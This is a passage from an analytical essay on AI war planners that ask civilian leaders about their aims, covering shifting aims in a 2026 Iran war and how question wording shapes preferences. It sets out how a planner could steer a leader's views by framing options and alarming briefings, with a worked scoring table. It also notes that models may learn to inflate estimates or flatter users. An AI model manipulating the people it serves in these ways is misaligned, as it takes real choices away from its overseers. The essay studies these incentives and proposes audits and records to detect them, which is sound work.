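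Both that staff and whoever sets *c* would have a good deal of power. In REVOIR the user decides how much her own time is worth. In a war planner, a contractor or a headquarters would be more likely to decide this, and a commander who wanted a free hand could get one by entering a high number for the leader's attention. Feaver would call this shirking, and it would be hard to detect because the planner would rate no question as worth asking. The leader should set the number herself, or at least see a sample of the questions that her planners did not send.

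### The speed objection

Lacey thinks a military that stops to ask will lose. He predicts that in American wars after 2030, AI will entirely control military operations, at least in the most decisive early engagements. He expects any country that insists on keeping people in the loop, where they approve each action, or even on the loop, where they watch and can step in, to be defeated. Officers will have to do their part before a war starts, so he thinks they will need the deepest possible understanding of war.

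His argument depends on artificial general intelligence, by which he means systems that perform every cognitive task at least as well as people. He expects it by 2035 even if he doubles the most pessimistic forecast he cites. He also says that Maven made targeting five times faster and that adding the language model Claude made it ten times faster again, which let American forces plan and carry out over 13,000 strikes on Iran in 38 days.

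The Cipher Brief's opinion piece *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed* argues that AI can shrink the time it takes to observe and interpret a situation to almost nothing, but the whole cycle still runs at human speed as long as a person decides. An enemy who removes the person will act orders of magnitude faster. Computer security may already work like this. According to an industry tracker cited in the piece, the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first attack that uses it fell below a year around 2021, below a month in 2025, and below a week and then a day in 2026. By the time a manager approves a repair, the attacker may already control the system.

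The objection is compatible with the rule for asking, since it amounts to a claim that an enemy acting at machine speed will raise *c* above the value of any answer. A country can't escape this by being more careful than its enemy, because the enemy's speed determines *c*. If the enemy can sink the minesweepers during the ten minutes the leader takes to reply, she would have wanted the planner not to ask.

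For some decisions this is plainly right, and navies already accept it when they let ships defend themselves automatically against missiles. Lacey's general prediction is much less certain, because no war has tested it and his best evidence points partly the other way. People use Maven to choose and order strikes, so the campaign against Iran shows how much faster a force can become while people still decide. The Cipher Brief's piece doesn't go as far as Lacey. It limits its case to a specific class of decisions and says that people "add real value" in planning, intelligence and logistics.

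Speed also lowers *h*, because nobody is likely to stop a mistaken strike early when events move faster, so the value of asking rises towards 24 while the harm from delay also grows. Two automated forces that answer each other's attacks within seconds would leave no time to correct a misunderstanding about what either government wanted. Both sides therefore have a strong reason to settle questions about aims before the shooting starts, rather than skip them.

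### Asking beforehand

Aims change more slowly than targets. The strikes on Iran came to about 340 a day, and no president could have considered each of them. But a decision on whether to keep clear of a neighbour's border covers thousands of strikes, and the leader may need to make it only once a week. A planner can also ask while it works. It can go on clearing mines, which serves either aim, while it waits to hear whether the leader wants the batteries destroyed. A headquarters that drafts with software like the Nellis tools could use some of the time it saves to wait for an answer.

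A leader's aims can still change quickly. Kennedy's plans for striking Cuba changed within a day, and aims may change fastest during the first hours of a war, when Lacey expects the machines to be fighting alone. For those hours the planner needs conditional answers, in which the leader says in advance what she would want if a particular thing happened. For example, would she accept a strike beside the neighbour's border if a launcher there was about to fire on a tanker? Should the bombers turn back if the coastal state asks for talks while they are in the air?

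The rule can also rank such questions. A conditional question causes no delay because the planner gets the answer in advance, but the answer is useful only if the situation arises. If there is a one-in-four chance that the planner will have to make the choice about the batteries with no time to ask, her answer now is worth a quarter of 24, or 6, minus the value of the attention it takes. A planner could go through hundreds of situations in this way and bring her the few that are both likely and serious.

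Lacey might accept much of this. The summary of his essay names commander's intent among the things that would decide victory, so he too expects people to settle the purpose in advance. A similar proposal in War on the Rocks would have commanders translate their intent for AI agents and come to trust them by watching how they perform when cut off from command. Such an exercise could also test conditional answers. Umpires would change the situation, record what the planner did, and then ask the leader what she would have wanted. When the American battalion commanders tried something similar with their own officers, the officers' actions matched what the commanders wanted in about half the cases, several of them by luck.

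A conditional answer can go out of date before the planner uses it. Kennedy's advisers had agreed on what to do if gunners shot down a U-2, but when it happened he held back. An outdated answer has the same effect as a wrong one, so by the earlier calculation the planner should still prefer a conditional answer to its own guess about the strike unless such answers are wrong more than about 44 percent of the time. For an irreversible act, though, the planner should use a conditional answer only when it can't reach her. The answer should also include an expiry date and her reason, which SYNTHComm's preset weights lack. If she wrote that the planner may strike near the border "because the neighbour has told us privately that it won't object", an officer who hears that the neighbour's government has fallen will know to ask her again.

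## Do political leaders have stable aims that a machine could learn?

A planner that stores a leader's answers for later use relies on her having aims that will hold for a while. The American war with Iran is a recent test case. President Donald Trump and his officials publicly described their aims dozens of times after the United States and Israel began bombing on 28 February 2026.

### Nine months of stated aims

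In his first announcement Trump called the strikes the "single greatest chance" for Iranians to take back their country, and he urged Iranian soldiers to help overthrow the government, according to Michigan Public's *How Trump's Iran war objectives have shifted over time* (2026). The strikes killed the supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei. On 2 March Trump set out four objectives: to destroy Iran's missiles and its capacity to make them, destroy its navy, ensure that it never got a nuclear weapon, and stop it from arming and directing armed groups abroad. He left out deposing the regime, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *White House offers shifting rationales for war with Iran*, and his defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said the same day that this was "not a so-called regime change war".

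Four days later Trump demanded "UNCONDITIONAL SURRENDER" and then the selection of acceptable new leaders. Axios reported in *Trump's Iran war messaging is all over the map* (2026) that he wanted to help pick the next supreme leader. Iran instead appointed Khamenei's son Mojtaba, whom Trump had called unacceptable. By 13 March Trump was telling NPR that Tehran didn't have to say it had surrendered as long as the United States was dominant. On 20 March he posted a list of five aims. Newsday (2026) reported that the list added the protection of Middle Eastern allies and no longer mentioned Iran's armed groups abroad. Trump also wrote that other countries should police the Strait of Hormuz, which Iran had closed in retaliation.

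On 7 April Trump announced that American forces had met and exceeded all their military objectives. By then he was making the reopening of the strait a condition for ending the fighting, according to Axios' *Trump's evolving endgame for the Iran war, in 6 quotes*. On 17 June the two governments signed a memorandum that called for an end to hostilities, an open strait and sixty days of talks on a final nuclear deal. Trump said it achieved everything he had set out to do, though The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump winds down the war he started with goals unmet* (2026) had already reported that Washington might have to lift sanctions in return.

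Iranian attacks on merchant ships ended the ceasefire, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s Iran Deal Has Collapsed, Leaving the U.S. With Few Good Options* (2026), and in August Trump turned to what he called economic warfare. On 11 November he said he wanted "total victory, not a 93 per cent victory", according to Republic World's *'America Did Not Start War with Iran'* (2026). CBS News' *Iran vows to break stalemate in 9-month war* reports that by 1 December he no longer wanted an agreement and planned to keep the naval blockade "as long as we need".

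### Which of these were changes of aim?

The administration denies that its aims changed. On 1 April the White House's *President Trump's Clear and Unchanging Objectives Drive Decisive Success Against Iranian Regime* (2026) called them "clear and unwavering" and cited more than thirty dated quotations from March. The defence is partly right, since most of the quotations mention Iran's missiles or navy, and many mention a nuclear weapon. Vice President JD Vance said on 2 March that whatever happened to the regime was "incidental" to stopping an Iranian bomb. Newsday notes that the administration never formally made regime change an objective.

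But the quotations don't match. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, gave two aims on 2 March, the missiles and the navy. On 30 March he gave four, adding the air force and the arms factories, and said that Trump had laid these out on the first night. The press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, included Iran's armed groups abroad in her list on 4 March but not on 30 March, although the White House had told the Associated Press about a week earlier that they remained a key goal.

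Some of the differences are only in how officials grouped things. The Pentagon usually counted missile factories under missiles, while others listed them separately. Forecasts of the war's length also changed constantly, but a leader can revise a forecast without changing aims. On 9 March, Trump called the war "very complete, pretty much", while the Defense Department posted that it was just the beginning. The moves from bombing to negotiation to blockade were mostly changes of method, and Axios notes that Trump insisted throughout that Iran must not get a nuclear weapon.

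The apparent changes in aims for the regime and the strait are harder to explain away. On 6 March, Trump made new leaders part of his terms for a deal. In late November, he said that regime change "was never a criteria for me", according to JNS's *Trump says Iran war funded through January, regime change not his goal* (2026). Either he dropped the aim or he had never fully held it. Reopening the strait was certainly a new aim. ABC News' *US goals have shifted after 6 months of Iran war* (2026) reports that the strait was open to everyone before the war and that reopening it was one of the main goals by August.

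The military gave the steadiest list of aims. On 4, 10 and 19 March General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, named Iran's missiles, its navy and its capacity to rebuild as military objectives. Planning software using Caine's list would have had a stable target all month, but it would have scored the campaign as a success while the strait stayed shut, much as in the example of the cliff batteries in the imaginary strait. Public statements aren't orders, though, and outsiders can't compare them with the classified directives that American planners received.

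At least four explanations fit a record like this, and a machine trying to learn the leader's aim should behave differently under each. They can all be true of different parts of the same war.

### One aim, badly reported

Trump may have wanted much the same thing all along and described it carelessly. In the first days of the war, the public had two video messages and a series of brief phone interviews to go on, and the objectives in them sometimes conflicted (Reuters, *Trump says he ordered Iran strikes to thwart Tehran's nuclear, missile programs*, 2026). *Former Trump official on White House's 'challenge' with standard practice* (Kellman and Amiri, Associated Press, 2026) collects the conflicting explanations and quotes the former official, David Schenker, who said that governments normally agree on the rationale before a war and then stick to it, "but that's a challenge for this administration."

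A planner that assumes leaders have stable aims should treat each remark as imperfect evidence of one aim. It should give a signed directive more weight than a phone interview, and it shouldn't count six officials repeating the same talking points as six pieces of evidence. It also shouldn't change its plans much after a single surprising remark.

The danger is that the planner may be wrong about whether the aim is stable. Suppose the leader with the closed strait makes ten remarks about whether the government on the cliffs must go. In the first seven she says it must, and in the last three she accepts that it may stay. Suppose also that each remark reflects her real aim with probability 0.7, and that the planner starts at even odds. If her aim never changes, the order of the remarks doesn't matter, and the planner should be about 97 percent sure that she wants the government gone. If there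 is a one-in-five chance that her aim flips between one remark and the next, the recent remarks count for much more, and the planner should be only about 21 percent sure that she still wants the government gone.

The remarks are weak evidence of whether she is a leader who changes her mind. A changeable leader is less than twice as likely as a constant one to make this sequence of remarks, so any conclusion the planner drew from them would depend mostly on what its designers assumed. The planner would learn more by asking her one question than by hearing ten more remarks.

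### An aim that moves with the cost

An assistance game doesn't require a leader's stated goals to stay the same. The machine has to learn *θ*, which determines how good each outcome is for her, taking into account deaths, the price of oil and what the neighbouring power does. A goal such as "remove the regime" or "reopen the strait" is then only the best available target given her beliefs, and it should change when they do.

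Much of the Iranian sequence looks like this. Madhani (2026), in *Trump’s flip-flopping gives juice to critics*, connects Trump's retreat from demanding unconditional surrender to nervous markets and falling poll numbers. The Council on Foreign Relations saw no military path to regime change. The political scientist Ian Bremmer, quoted by Common Dreams, said in March that Rubio's revised goals made it much easier to declare victory and stop. Trump has disputed that the costs surprised him. According to a Hebrew report on an Israeli news site, he told a rally in Mississippi in late October that he had expected oil prices to rise much more and had been entirely willing to accept it. He said this eight months into the war, with an election coming, so it is weak evidence of what he thought in February.

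If this explanation is right, a planner should learn the leader's trade-offs instead of her current target. It should ask how many weeks of closed shipping she would accept to get rid of the missiles, and return to her when its estimates of what that would take change. If she gives up an aim, the planner shouldn't conclude that she never wanted it. In the interview where Trump denied that regime change had been a criterion, he also called it "probably doable". A leader who drops an aim because it would take too much may return to it when it would take less, as may have happened with Kennedy and the Soviet bombers in Cuba.

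On 27 February the Strait of Hormuz was still open, so reopening it was not yet an aim. But a planner could easily have asked what the president would give up to reopen it if Iran closed it.

### Two bets in a casino

Leaders may not have settled trade-offs for a machine to learn either. In the early 1970s the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people pairs of bets, first in the laboratory and then on the floor of the Four Queens casino in Las Vegas. In one pair, the first bet gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The second gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both bets were worth 9 chips on average.

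When the gamblers chose between the bets, they picked each about equally often. When they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, they priced the long shot higher about 88 percent of the time. Most of those who had chosen the safer bet still asked more for the other one. The usual explanation is that people focus on the chance of winning when they choose and on the size of the prize when they name a price. In 1979 the economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to show that the effect came from poor experimental design, but they found the same effect.

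Lichtenstein and Slovic concluded that people often construct a preference when asked for it, using whatever the question brings to mind. In the strait, escorting tankers resembles the safer bet and a campaign to take the cliffs resembles the long shot. If the planner asks the leader to choose between them, it might learn that she prefers the escorts. If it asks how many ships she would risk for each, it might learn that she cares more about the cliffs. Neither answer is a mistake that more data could correct.

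Trump's remarks about tolls may be of this kind. In June he said the strait would be "permanently toll free", but ABC News reports that at other times he suggested the United States might charge ships a toll itself. He may have had no view on tolls until somebody brought them up.

Unlike a tourist gambling in a casino, a president has advisers, and the stakes give him a reason to think hard. Market experience also seems to reduce some of these effects among professional traders, but few leaders gain similar experience by directing several wars.

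To check whether a leader's answer depends on how a question is worded, an AI planner could ask her an important question in two forms, first having her choose between outcomes and then asking how much she would give up for each. If the answers agree, the planner can rely on them for a while. If they don't, it should show her the disagreement rather than average them, then record what she decides as a decision, with the date and the question that produced it. This gives the planner's wording some influence over what she comes to want, which is itself a problem.

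### Vague on purpose

A leader may also know what she wants and have good reasons not to say. Franklin Roosevelt's 1943 demand for Germany's unconditional surrender helped keep the Allies together partly because it postponed their argument about what to do with Germany afterwards. The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in 1959 that officials can often agree on a policy without agreeing on what it is for. If some ministers want the strait open and others want the coastal government gone, the cabinet can still agree to send the fleet, but a clear statement of the aim might bring the cabinet down.

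Vagueness also helps in bargaining. In March Trump told Axios that he could "go long and take over the whole thing" or end the war within days, and he later declined to say whether Mojtaba Khamenei was a target. An Iranian negotiator who can't tell what Trump intends has to allow for the worse possibility. Vagueness has a drawback at home, where only 33 percent of respondents in a March Reuters-Ipsos poll said Trump had clearly explained the mission's purpose. But from outside, a bluff can look like indecision, and nothing public shows which this was.

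If a leader is deliberately vague, her speeches are poor evidence of her aim because she chose the words for their effect on others. An AI planner should ask her in private and accept "leave that open" as a complete answer. It can then favour plans that work under every interpretation she wants to keep open, such as clearing the mines.

The planner's own estimates become a security risk in this negotiation. Software that is uncertain about the leader's objective might store a 70 percent probability that she would accept a toll of a particular size. The coastal state would very much like to see that estimate of her bottom line. A human aide who has guessed the same thing can keep it in his head. The leader may reasonably decide that some parts of her aim should never go into the system, and the planner then has to work without information it cannot get by asking.

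### Values that share no scale

All of these explanations allow for a leader with a consistent aim, even if she hides it or has to work it out first. In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) argues that there may be no such aim to find. He draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that liberty, equality, justice and mercy can conflict and that no common measure exists for ranking them. On Berlin's view, there is no fact about how much mercy a given amount of justice is worth.

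The reward function in an assistance game gives every outcome a number, so it ranks each outcome as better than, worse than or equal to any other. Spizzirri says that if Berlin is right, no such function can represent human values completely. Whoever writes one has to pick arbitrary weights, switch between conflicting rankings, or cover only some of the values. He counts assistance games among the methods with this problem.

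Suppose the leader can't decide between the escorts, which would save lives, and the campaign, which would permanently protect a small allied state from the coastal government. According to a familiar argument in the philosophy of choice, if she values them equally, a slight improvement to the escorts, such as finishing a day sooner, should settle the matter. If she still can't decide, they weren't equal, and neither was better. She may also be unsure of her own values, and her behaviour would look the same. In both cases the planner should stop asking her to compare them, because a more precise question won't get a more precise answer.

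Engineers can avoid ranking every option on a single scale by keeping a Pareto frontier, the set of options that no other option beats on every count. The planner would show the leader the escorts and the campaign and discard anything worse than either in every respect. Spizzirri replies that this only postpones the problem, since somebody must eventually pick one. Software that picks must use hidden weights or choose arbitrarily, and asking a person every time is impractical when there are many decisions.

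That last objection is strong against a system making thousands of decisions a day, but much weaker against an AI war planner that brings a leader a few decisions about ends, because in a democracy she is supposed to make those decisions. Spizzirri also says the trap begins when a specification stops changing in response to what it governs. An assistance game that keeps learning is less closed than a fixed objective, but its list of possible aims and its assumption of a single scale still don't change.

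A leader can still act consistently if Berlin is right. Once she has chosen the escorts and made similar choices since, a utility function may describe her choices quite well. But those choices would have created the ranking it describes, so the planner couldn't have found that ranking before she made them.

### Answering to a role

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll, Matija Franklin and Hal Ashton argue that preferences capture human values badly, partly because values may be incommensurable. They argue that AI systems should instead meet normative standards suited to their social role, such as that of an assistant, and that the people affected should negotiate those standards. A good accountant, for example, follows the standards of accounting and considers her client's wishes within them, rather than doing whatever the client would most like.

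An AI war planner's role would be something like a staff officer's. Its standards might require it to offer options that serve different ends, estimate costs honestly and state the assumptions behind its estimates. It would have to point out when the directive omits something important, obey the law of war and accept the leader's decision. Inspectors could check most of this without knowing what the leader really wants. For example, they could give the planner a directive that doesn't mention the strait and see whether it asks what should happen if the enemy closes it. The standards would apply whether the leader's aim was stable, shifting, half-formed or secret.

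Under this idea, the planner must still estimate what the civilian leader wants, because it has to choose which options to show her. But the estimate would be there to help her decide, and the planner would have no authority to act on it against her instructions. That fits the civilian's right to be wrong better than an off-switch calculation does.

A role can also have bad standards. Huntington's objective control set standards for the officer's role, and so did the habit that kept Powell's advice within his president's goals. If the armed services alone wrote the planner's standards, they might well require a clear end state before planning starts. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone concerned to take part in setting the standards, which in a war would mean at least the government, the legislature and the soldiers who carry out the plans. The people living on the cliffs would have no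 say and would have to rely on the law of war to protect their interests.

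## Can a planner that asks questions steer the answers?

People partly form their preferences as they answer questions, so whoever words the questions and picks the options has some influence over what a leader ends up wanting. Staff officers had this influence long before software did. An AI planner that asks a leader many questions and drafts every option she sees could have more of it.

### Two unacceptable options and a reasonable one

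A staff officer who wants the leader to choose escorts for the tankers can list them between two plans she would never accept, such as abandoning the strait and invading the coastal state. He doesn't have to argue for the escorts or say anything false. The National Interest's *"Option C" and Other Gimmicks* (2013) cites Leslie Gelb and Richard Betts's history of the Vietnam War, which describes policy papers that put a middle option between humiliating defeat and total war. The middle option, usually a gradual increase in troops, looked like the only reasonable choice each time, and the increases added up to an enormous commitment.

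President Obama thought his generals were doing something similar during the 2009 review of the war in Afghanistan. According to Woodward's *Obama's Wars* (2010), General McChrystal showed him three options on 9 October. The smallest added 10,000 to 11,000 troops, mainly to train Afghan forces. The others added 40,000 and 85,000 to protect the population. Woodward suspects that the largest was there to make the 40,000 look more appealing. McChrystal may have had an innocent reason, since he later said that 40,000 was too few for a fully resourced counterinsurgency and 85,000 came closer, but the armed forces didn't have 85,000 troops to send.

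The numbers also depended on an aim that was already in doubt. On McChrystal's slides, the goal was to "defeat" the Taliban. Hillary Clinton, the secretary of state, asked him whether he could manage with fewer troops if the mission was only to degrade them, and he said no. The next day he told the president that a different mission would change the request, but he showed the same three numbers. On 30 October Obama asked the Joint Chiefs for "three real options". General George Casey, the head of the Army, still thought the mission was to defeat the Taliban. When Obama said it was to disrupt them, Casey told him this made a big difference to the number of troops required.

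On 11 November Admiral Mike Mullen, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, presented four options. He said the first, 85,000 troops, was impossible. The second was the 40,000. The third, 30,000 to 35,000, was the same plan but delayed the decision on the last brigade for a year. The fourth, 20,000, came from Vice President Joe Biden and General James Cartwright, Mullen's deputy, and Obama had insisted on seeing it. General David Petraeus, the regional commander, said a war game had shown that 20,000 wouldn't work, and Obama accepted this. Woodward writes that the war game had mostly been a discussion, and that the two men who might have explained this, Cartwright and the director of national intelligence, weren't in the room. Obama later told Woodward that he had not based his decisions on any particular war game.

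Obama complained that two of the four options were unrealistic and the other two were really the same. Mullen replied that the military had tried to present a range but believed McChrystal's option was the best. Robert Gates, the defence secretary, conceded that they owed the president another option. According to Woodward, it never came, and Obama had to help design one himself.

The military had complaints too. For *Obama vs. the Generals* (2013), Rosa Brooks, a Pentagon appointee during the review, interviewed a dozen serving and recently retired senior officers. (She is not Risa Brooks, the critic of Huntington.) Many thought the White House assumed the military inflated every request. One retired general said that if the military asked for 40,000 troops, the White House would immediately say 20,000, without thinking that was the right number. A former White House official told her that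 the president's staff had felt manipulated.

Both sides may have been right, because each side's habit gives the other a reason to continue. If the White House halves every request, a commander who needs 50,000 troops has to ask for 100,000, and the White House is then right to halve it. The leader can no longer tell from the number what the job requires. An AI planner trained on past requests and replies could learn to inflate its estimates without being told to.

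The evidence about motives is weaker than the evidence about the options. Rosa Brooks's sources are mostly anonymous, and Woodward's *Obama's Wars*, based on interviews and documents he received, is not a comprehensive account, according to a review in *Strategic Studies Quarterly*. In *Was Obama's 2009 Afghanistan Surge Based on Sound Strategy?*, Warden (2013) even credits Obama with being "judicious in considering multiple options", though he doubts the logic of the plan.

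The National Interest argues that leaders who recognize the trick can correct for it, but Obama recognized it, complained twice, and still sent 30,000 troops, a number within the range of the military's third option. A leader who knows that two options are padding can't choose a plan that nobody has drafted. Obama may also have felt that asking had limited his freedom. Small Wars Journal's *Book review* (2010) quotes Leon Panetta, then director of the CIA, as saying that no Democratic president can go against military advice, "especially if he asked for it".

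### When changing her mind raises the score

The generals believed in their plan, but a machine could steer a leader without preferring any plan, just because its designers rewarded it for satisfying her. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) explains why.

In an assistance game, the person's aim *θ* stays fixed while the machine learns it. Carroll and colleagues let *θ* change, and they use it to include anything that affects how the person judges outcomes, such as her beliefs and emotions. Their transition rule, *T*(*s*′, *θ*′ | *s*, *θ*, *a*), gives the probability of the next situation *s*′ and her next state of mind *θ*′, both of which can depend on the machine's action *a*. If the machine's actions can change *θ*, its designers have to decide which *θ* to use when scoring those actions.

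In their main example, a recommendation system can show Bob conspiracy theories. The first one scores −100 because he hates the idea, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, so each later one scores +100. A system that maximizes his total satisfaction over three or more steps will therefore convert him, though he would have objected beforehand.

The same can happen over the strait. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the leader values a week of escorts at +20 and a week of bombing the cliffs at −40, but that after one week of alarming briefings about the missile batteries she would value them at +10 and +50. The planner can propose escorts for ten weeks and leave her views alone, or propose bombing and brief her alarmingly from the start.

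| Which of her views scores the plans | Escorts | Bombing with alarming briefings |
|---|---|---|
| Her view in each week | 200 | 410 |
| Her view at the start | 200 | −400 |
| Her view at the end | 200 | 500 |

A planner scored each week on the view she holds that week loses 40 at first and then gains 50 a week, so steering her raises its total score if the campaign lasts at least four weeks. Carroll and colleagues proved a general version of this result for a simple case with two possible states of mind and no way back to the first. If the long-run average score is higher after the change than it could be without the change, a planner with a long enough horizon will always make the change.

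Scoring by her final view is worse, because changing her view then raises the score within a single week. Carroll and colleagues think the usual training of language models resembles this method, since people rate an answer after it has already influenced them. They suggest this may help explain why models flatter their users.

Scoring the planner on her initial view keeps it from steering her in the table, but can give it a reason to steer her in other cases. If the coastal state starts sinking hospital ships and she decides without any prompting that the cliffs must be bombed, a planner still scored on her first view would gain by talking her out of it. Serving her initial view can also change her. Carroll and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet. A machine that serves this ambition pushes him into a life he comes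 to hate, and then keeps him there.

Giving the planner a shorter horizon removes some of its incentives to steer the answers, because it has less time to benefit from changing someone's mind. But some kinds of influence bring an immediate benefit, as clickbait does.

They compare eight ways of scoring in all, and each either leaves an incentive for unwanted influence or makes the machine too cautious to be much use. The strictest allows only behaviour that every possible version of the person would like at least as much as the machine doing nothing. In the table, bombing fails this test because the leader as she is now would score it at −400. Escorts pass, since both versions of her value them above zero. If the briefings would have turned her against escorts, though, only doing nothing would pass, which in a war still leaves her with whatever her generals propose.

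These small examples prove that such incentives can exist, but not that any planner now acts on them. The model can't distinguish manipulation from good advice. Its equations represent Bundy's and McNamara's questions, which changed what Kennedy wanted, in the same way as alarming briefings. Carroll and colleagues accept that somebody has to judge which influence is legitimate.

### How well AI persuades

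An incentive to steer a leader matters only if the software can do it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 people held 18,978 text conversations. In the first, each person rated a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a human or an AI persuader, and then rated it again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. The researchers compared the change in ratings with the effect of a chat unrelated to politics.

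The AI systems moved people 8.2 points further than ordinary online workers, 5.6 points further than the best performers in a persuasion tournament, and 4.6 points further than elite debaters. The 56 debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing. Later, 43 of them practised against the AI and studied what it would have said in their place, but still trailed it by 4.1 points.

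In another experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, talking to the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, and talking to professional fundraisers raised it by 7 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Across the experiments on opinions, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and people could hardly tell which persuaders gave them false information.

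None of this shows that AI can persuade a head of government. The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers about questions where they had little to lose. Nobody told them whether they were talking to a machine, and the AI was instructed to persuade them. A prime minister has advisers who disagree with one another and a public record to defend, and probably knows more about the subject. The AI's lead over human persuaders was smaller among people who knew more about the issue, at 5.4 points compared with 7.0.

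The AI's effect on opinions also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers surveyed participants again five to ten months later. That is less reassuring for a crisis that lasts thirteen days than for an election. A planner also might not have to persuade the leader if it had already convinced the staff who brief her.

Hackenburg and colleagues measured how well AI persuades through open argument, which a leader can at least notice. McChrystal's three options could influence Obama without any argument, and the experiments didn't test how well an AI can influence a leader that way.

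### Plans that hide a choice

A planner can also lead a headquarters away from a decision without favouring any outcome. Christopher Denzel, a Marine Corps planner at US Forces Japan, describes this from experience in *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It's Not* (Denzel, 2026). His colleagues used language models, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet inside Maven, to draft and revise a campaign plan for the command, which has to keep forces ready, manage an alliance, carry out policy and conduct diplomacy, often all at once.

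The planners asked the models to define the command's roles and missions. Each version grouped the tasks neatly and seemed plausible, but each failed in a different place, usually because it subordinated one role to another. Because new versions took so little effort, the planners could compare many of them and see where each failed. They concluded that no single version would work. On their recommendation, the commander kept three separate roles, each with its own missions.

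Denzel worries more about headquarters that stop at the first good draft. Language models readily produce plans with evenly weighted objectives, and such a plan looks finished even if nobody has decided which objective should take priority when resources are short. He has seen staffs treat coherent AI recommendations as an acceptable substitute for a decision. In the strait, a draft might promise to reopen shipping, weaken the coastal state and reassure the neighbouring power. The leader could approve it without learning that the first two goals need the same ships.

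He thinks better data or prompts can't fix this, because a commander chooses priorities rather than finding them in the data. He is probably right about the choice itself, but software could do more than he allows to point out that a choice is missing, for example by checking whether two objectives need the same ships. His evidence is his own account of one headquarters' experience, with no comparison group.

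### Keeping the choice with the leader

Denzel's remedy is to show commanders several rival framings and where each one fails. Teaching at the Norwegian staff college gives this some support. Sookermany and Slensvik (2026) report in *Military Operational Thinking in an Age of Artificial Intelligence* that student teams who followed the standard procedure reached similar plans quickly. Teams who spent longer on the problem, for instance by asking how the enemy's leaders understood risk, reached markedly different conclusions about what the operation had to achieve. This is the teachers' impression, and the different conclusions weren't necessarily better. Sookermany and Slensvik also warn that AI strengthens whichever planning tradition is used to frame the problem, so five framings from one model may be versions of the same idea.

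Rival framings should therefore differ in aim as well as size. The planner could name, beside each option, the aim or mixture of aims that would make it the best choice. That test would have ruled out the 85,000-troop option, because those troops didn't exist, and shown that the 30,000 and 40,000 options were one plan for one aim.

Stating the trade-offs also helps, as another argument in the 2009 review shows. The generals wanted an Afghan army and police of 400,000. Obama learned that this would cost $55 billion to build and $8 billion a year indefinitely, and that the figure came from a standard ratio of security forces to population, although the insurgency was mostly confined to part of the country. He refused to authorize a force of that size. But whoever states the trade-offs can get them wrong, and one of the arguments Obama heard relied on a war game that supposedly ruled out 20,000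 troops. People who didn't produce a planner's estimates need to check them.

Independent advisers did some of that checking for Obama. Cartwright helped create the only option that McChrystal's side didn't want. At the request of the president's staff, Karl Eikenberry, the ambassador in Kabul, sent cables arguing against a large troop increase. Mullen called this "a betrayal of our system". Advisers like these need protection from the people they contradict, and they have to be present when their work comes up. A second AI planner needs no such protection, but the leader should hear its objections directly, not through the first planner's summary.

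The last safeguard is a record of what the planner asked. Douglas Lute, of the National Security Council staff, kept a list of questions for the generals. When McChrystal failed in two meetings to say how likely he was to meet the 400,000 target with good recruits, Lute listed the question for the next one. McChrystal then admitted that the risk was high for the police. Obama also left a record of his decision by dictating a "terms sheet," which Small Wars Journal's *Woodward describes Obama's incoherent "terms sheet"* (2010) likens to a legal contract. But a record of the decision alone wouldn't show how the options had shaped it. An AI planner's record should include the exact wording and order of its questions, the leader's answers, and the options it considered but didn't show her, with its reasons for leaving them out.

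Inspectors could use such a file to do a test that no one could have done with McChrystal. They could rerun the same software on the same situation, with stand-ins for the leader who start with different aims, and see whether its questions move them all towards the same plan. Stand-ins, especially language models, may not respond as she would, so a test that found no steering wouldn't prove that the planner had left her free to choose. But if stand-ins who started out wanting escorts and stand-ins who started out wanting the talks to survive all chose to bomb the cliffs, the ministry would have good reason to stop using the software.

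## Whose aims count when there are several principals?

In an assistance game, the machine learns from one person, and in the example of the closed strait, one leader has so far had the last word. In many wars, no single person does. An American president shares power over war with Congress, allies fight the same enemy with different aims, and ministers in one government describe the same war differently. A planner that asks what its principal wants may get several answers, and it needs some rule for deciding whose answer counts.

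### A president and a Congress

The US Constitution makes the president commander in chief but gives Congress the power to declare war. In 1973 Congress passed the War Powers Resolution to strengthen its role in decisions about war. A president who sends forces into hostilities without Congress's approval must report to it within 48 hours and stop after 60 days, or 90 with an extension. He must withdraw them sooner if both houses direct him to by concurrent resolution, which he can't veto because it never goes to him.

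Congress never authorized the 2026 war with Iran. As the 60-day limit approached, the administration argued that the April ceasefire had stopped the clock, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to advance latest attempt to limit Trump's Iran war powers*. The House refused to intervene in March and again, by a single vote, in April. It passed a war powers resolution on 3 June, and the Senate adopted the same resolution on 23 June by 50 votes to 48. ABC News' *Congress passes war powers resolution, offering rare rebuke of Trump* (2026) quotes a White House official who said the vote had "no significance" because there were no hostilities left to end, but American forces were bombing Iran again two weeks later.

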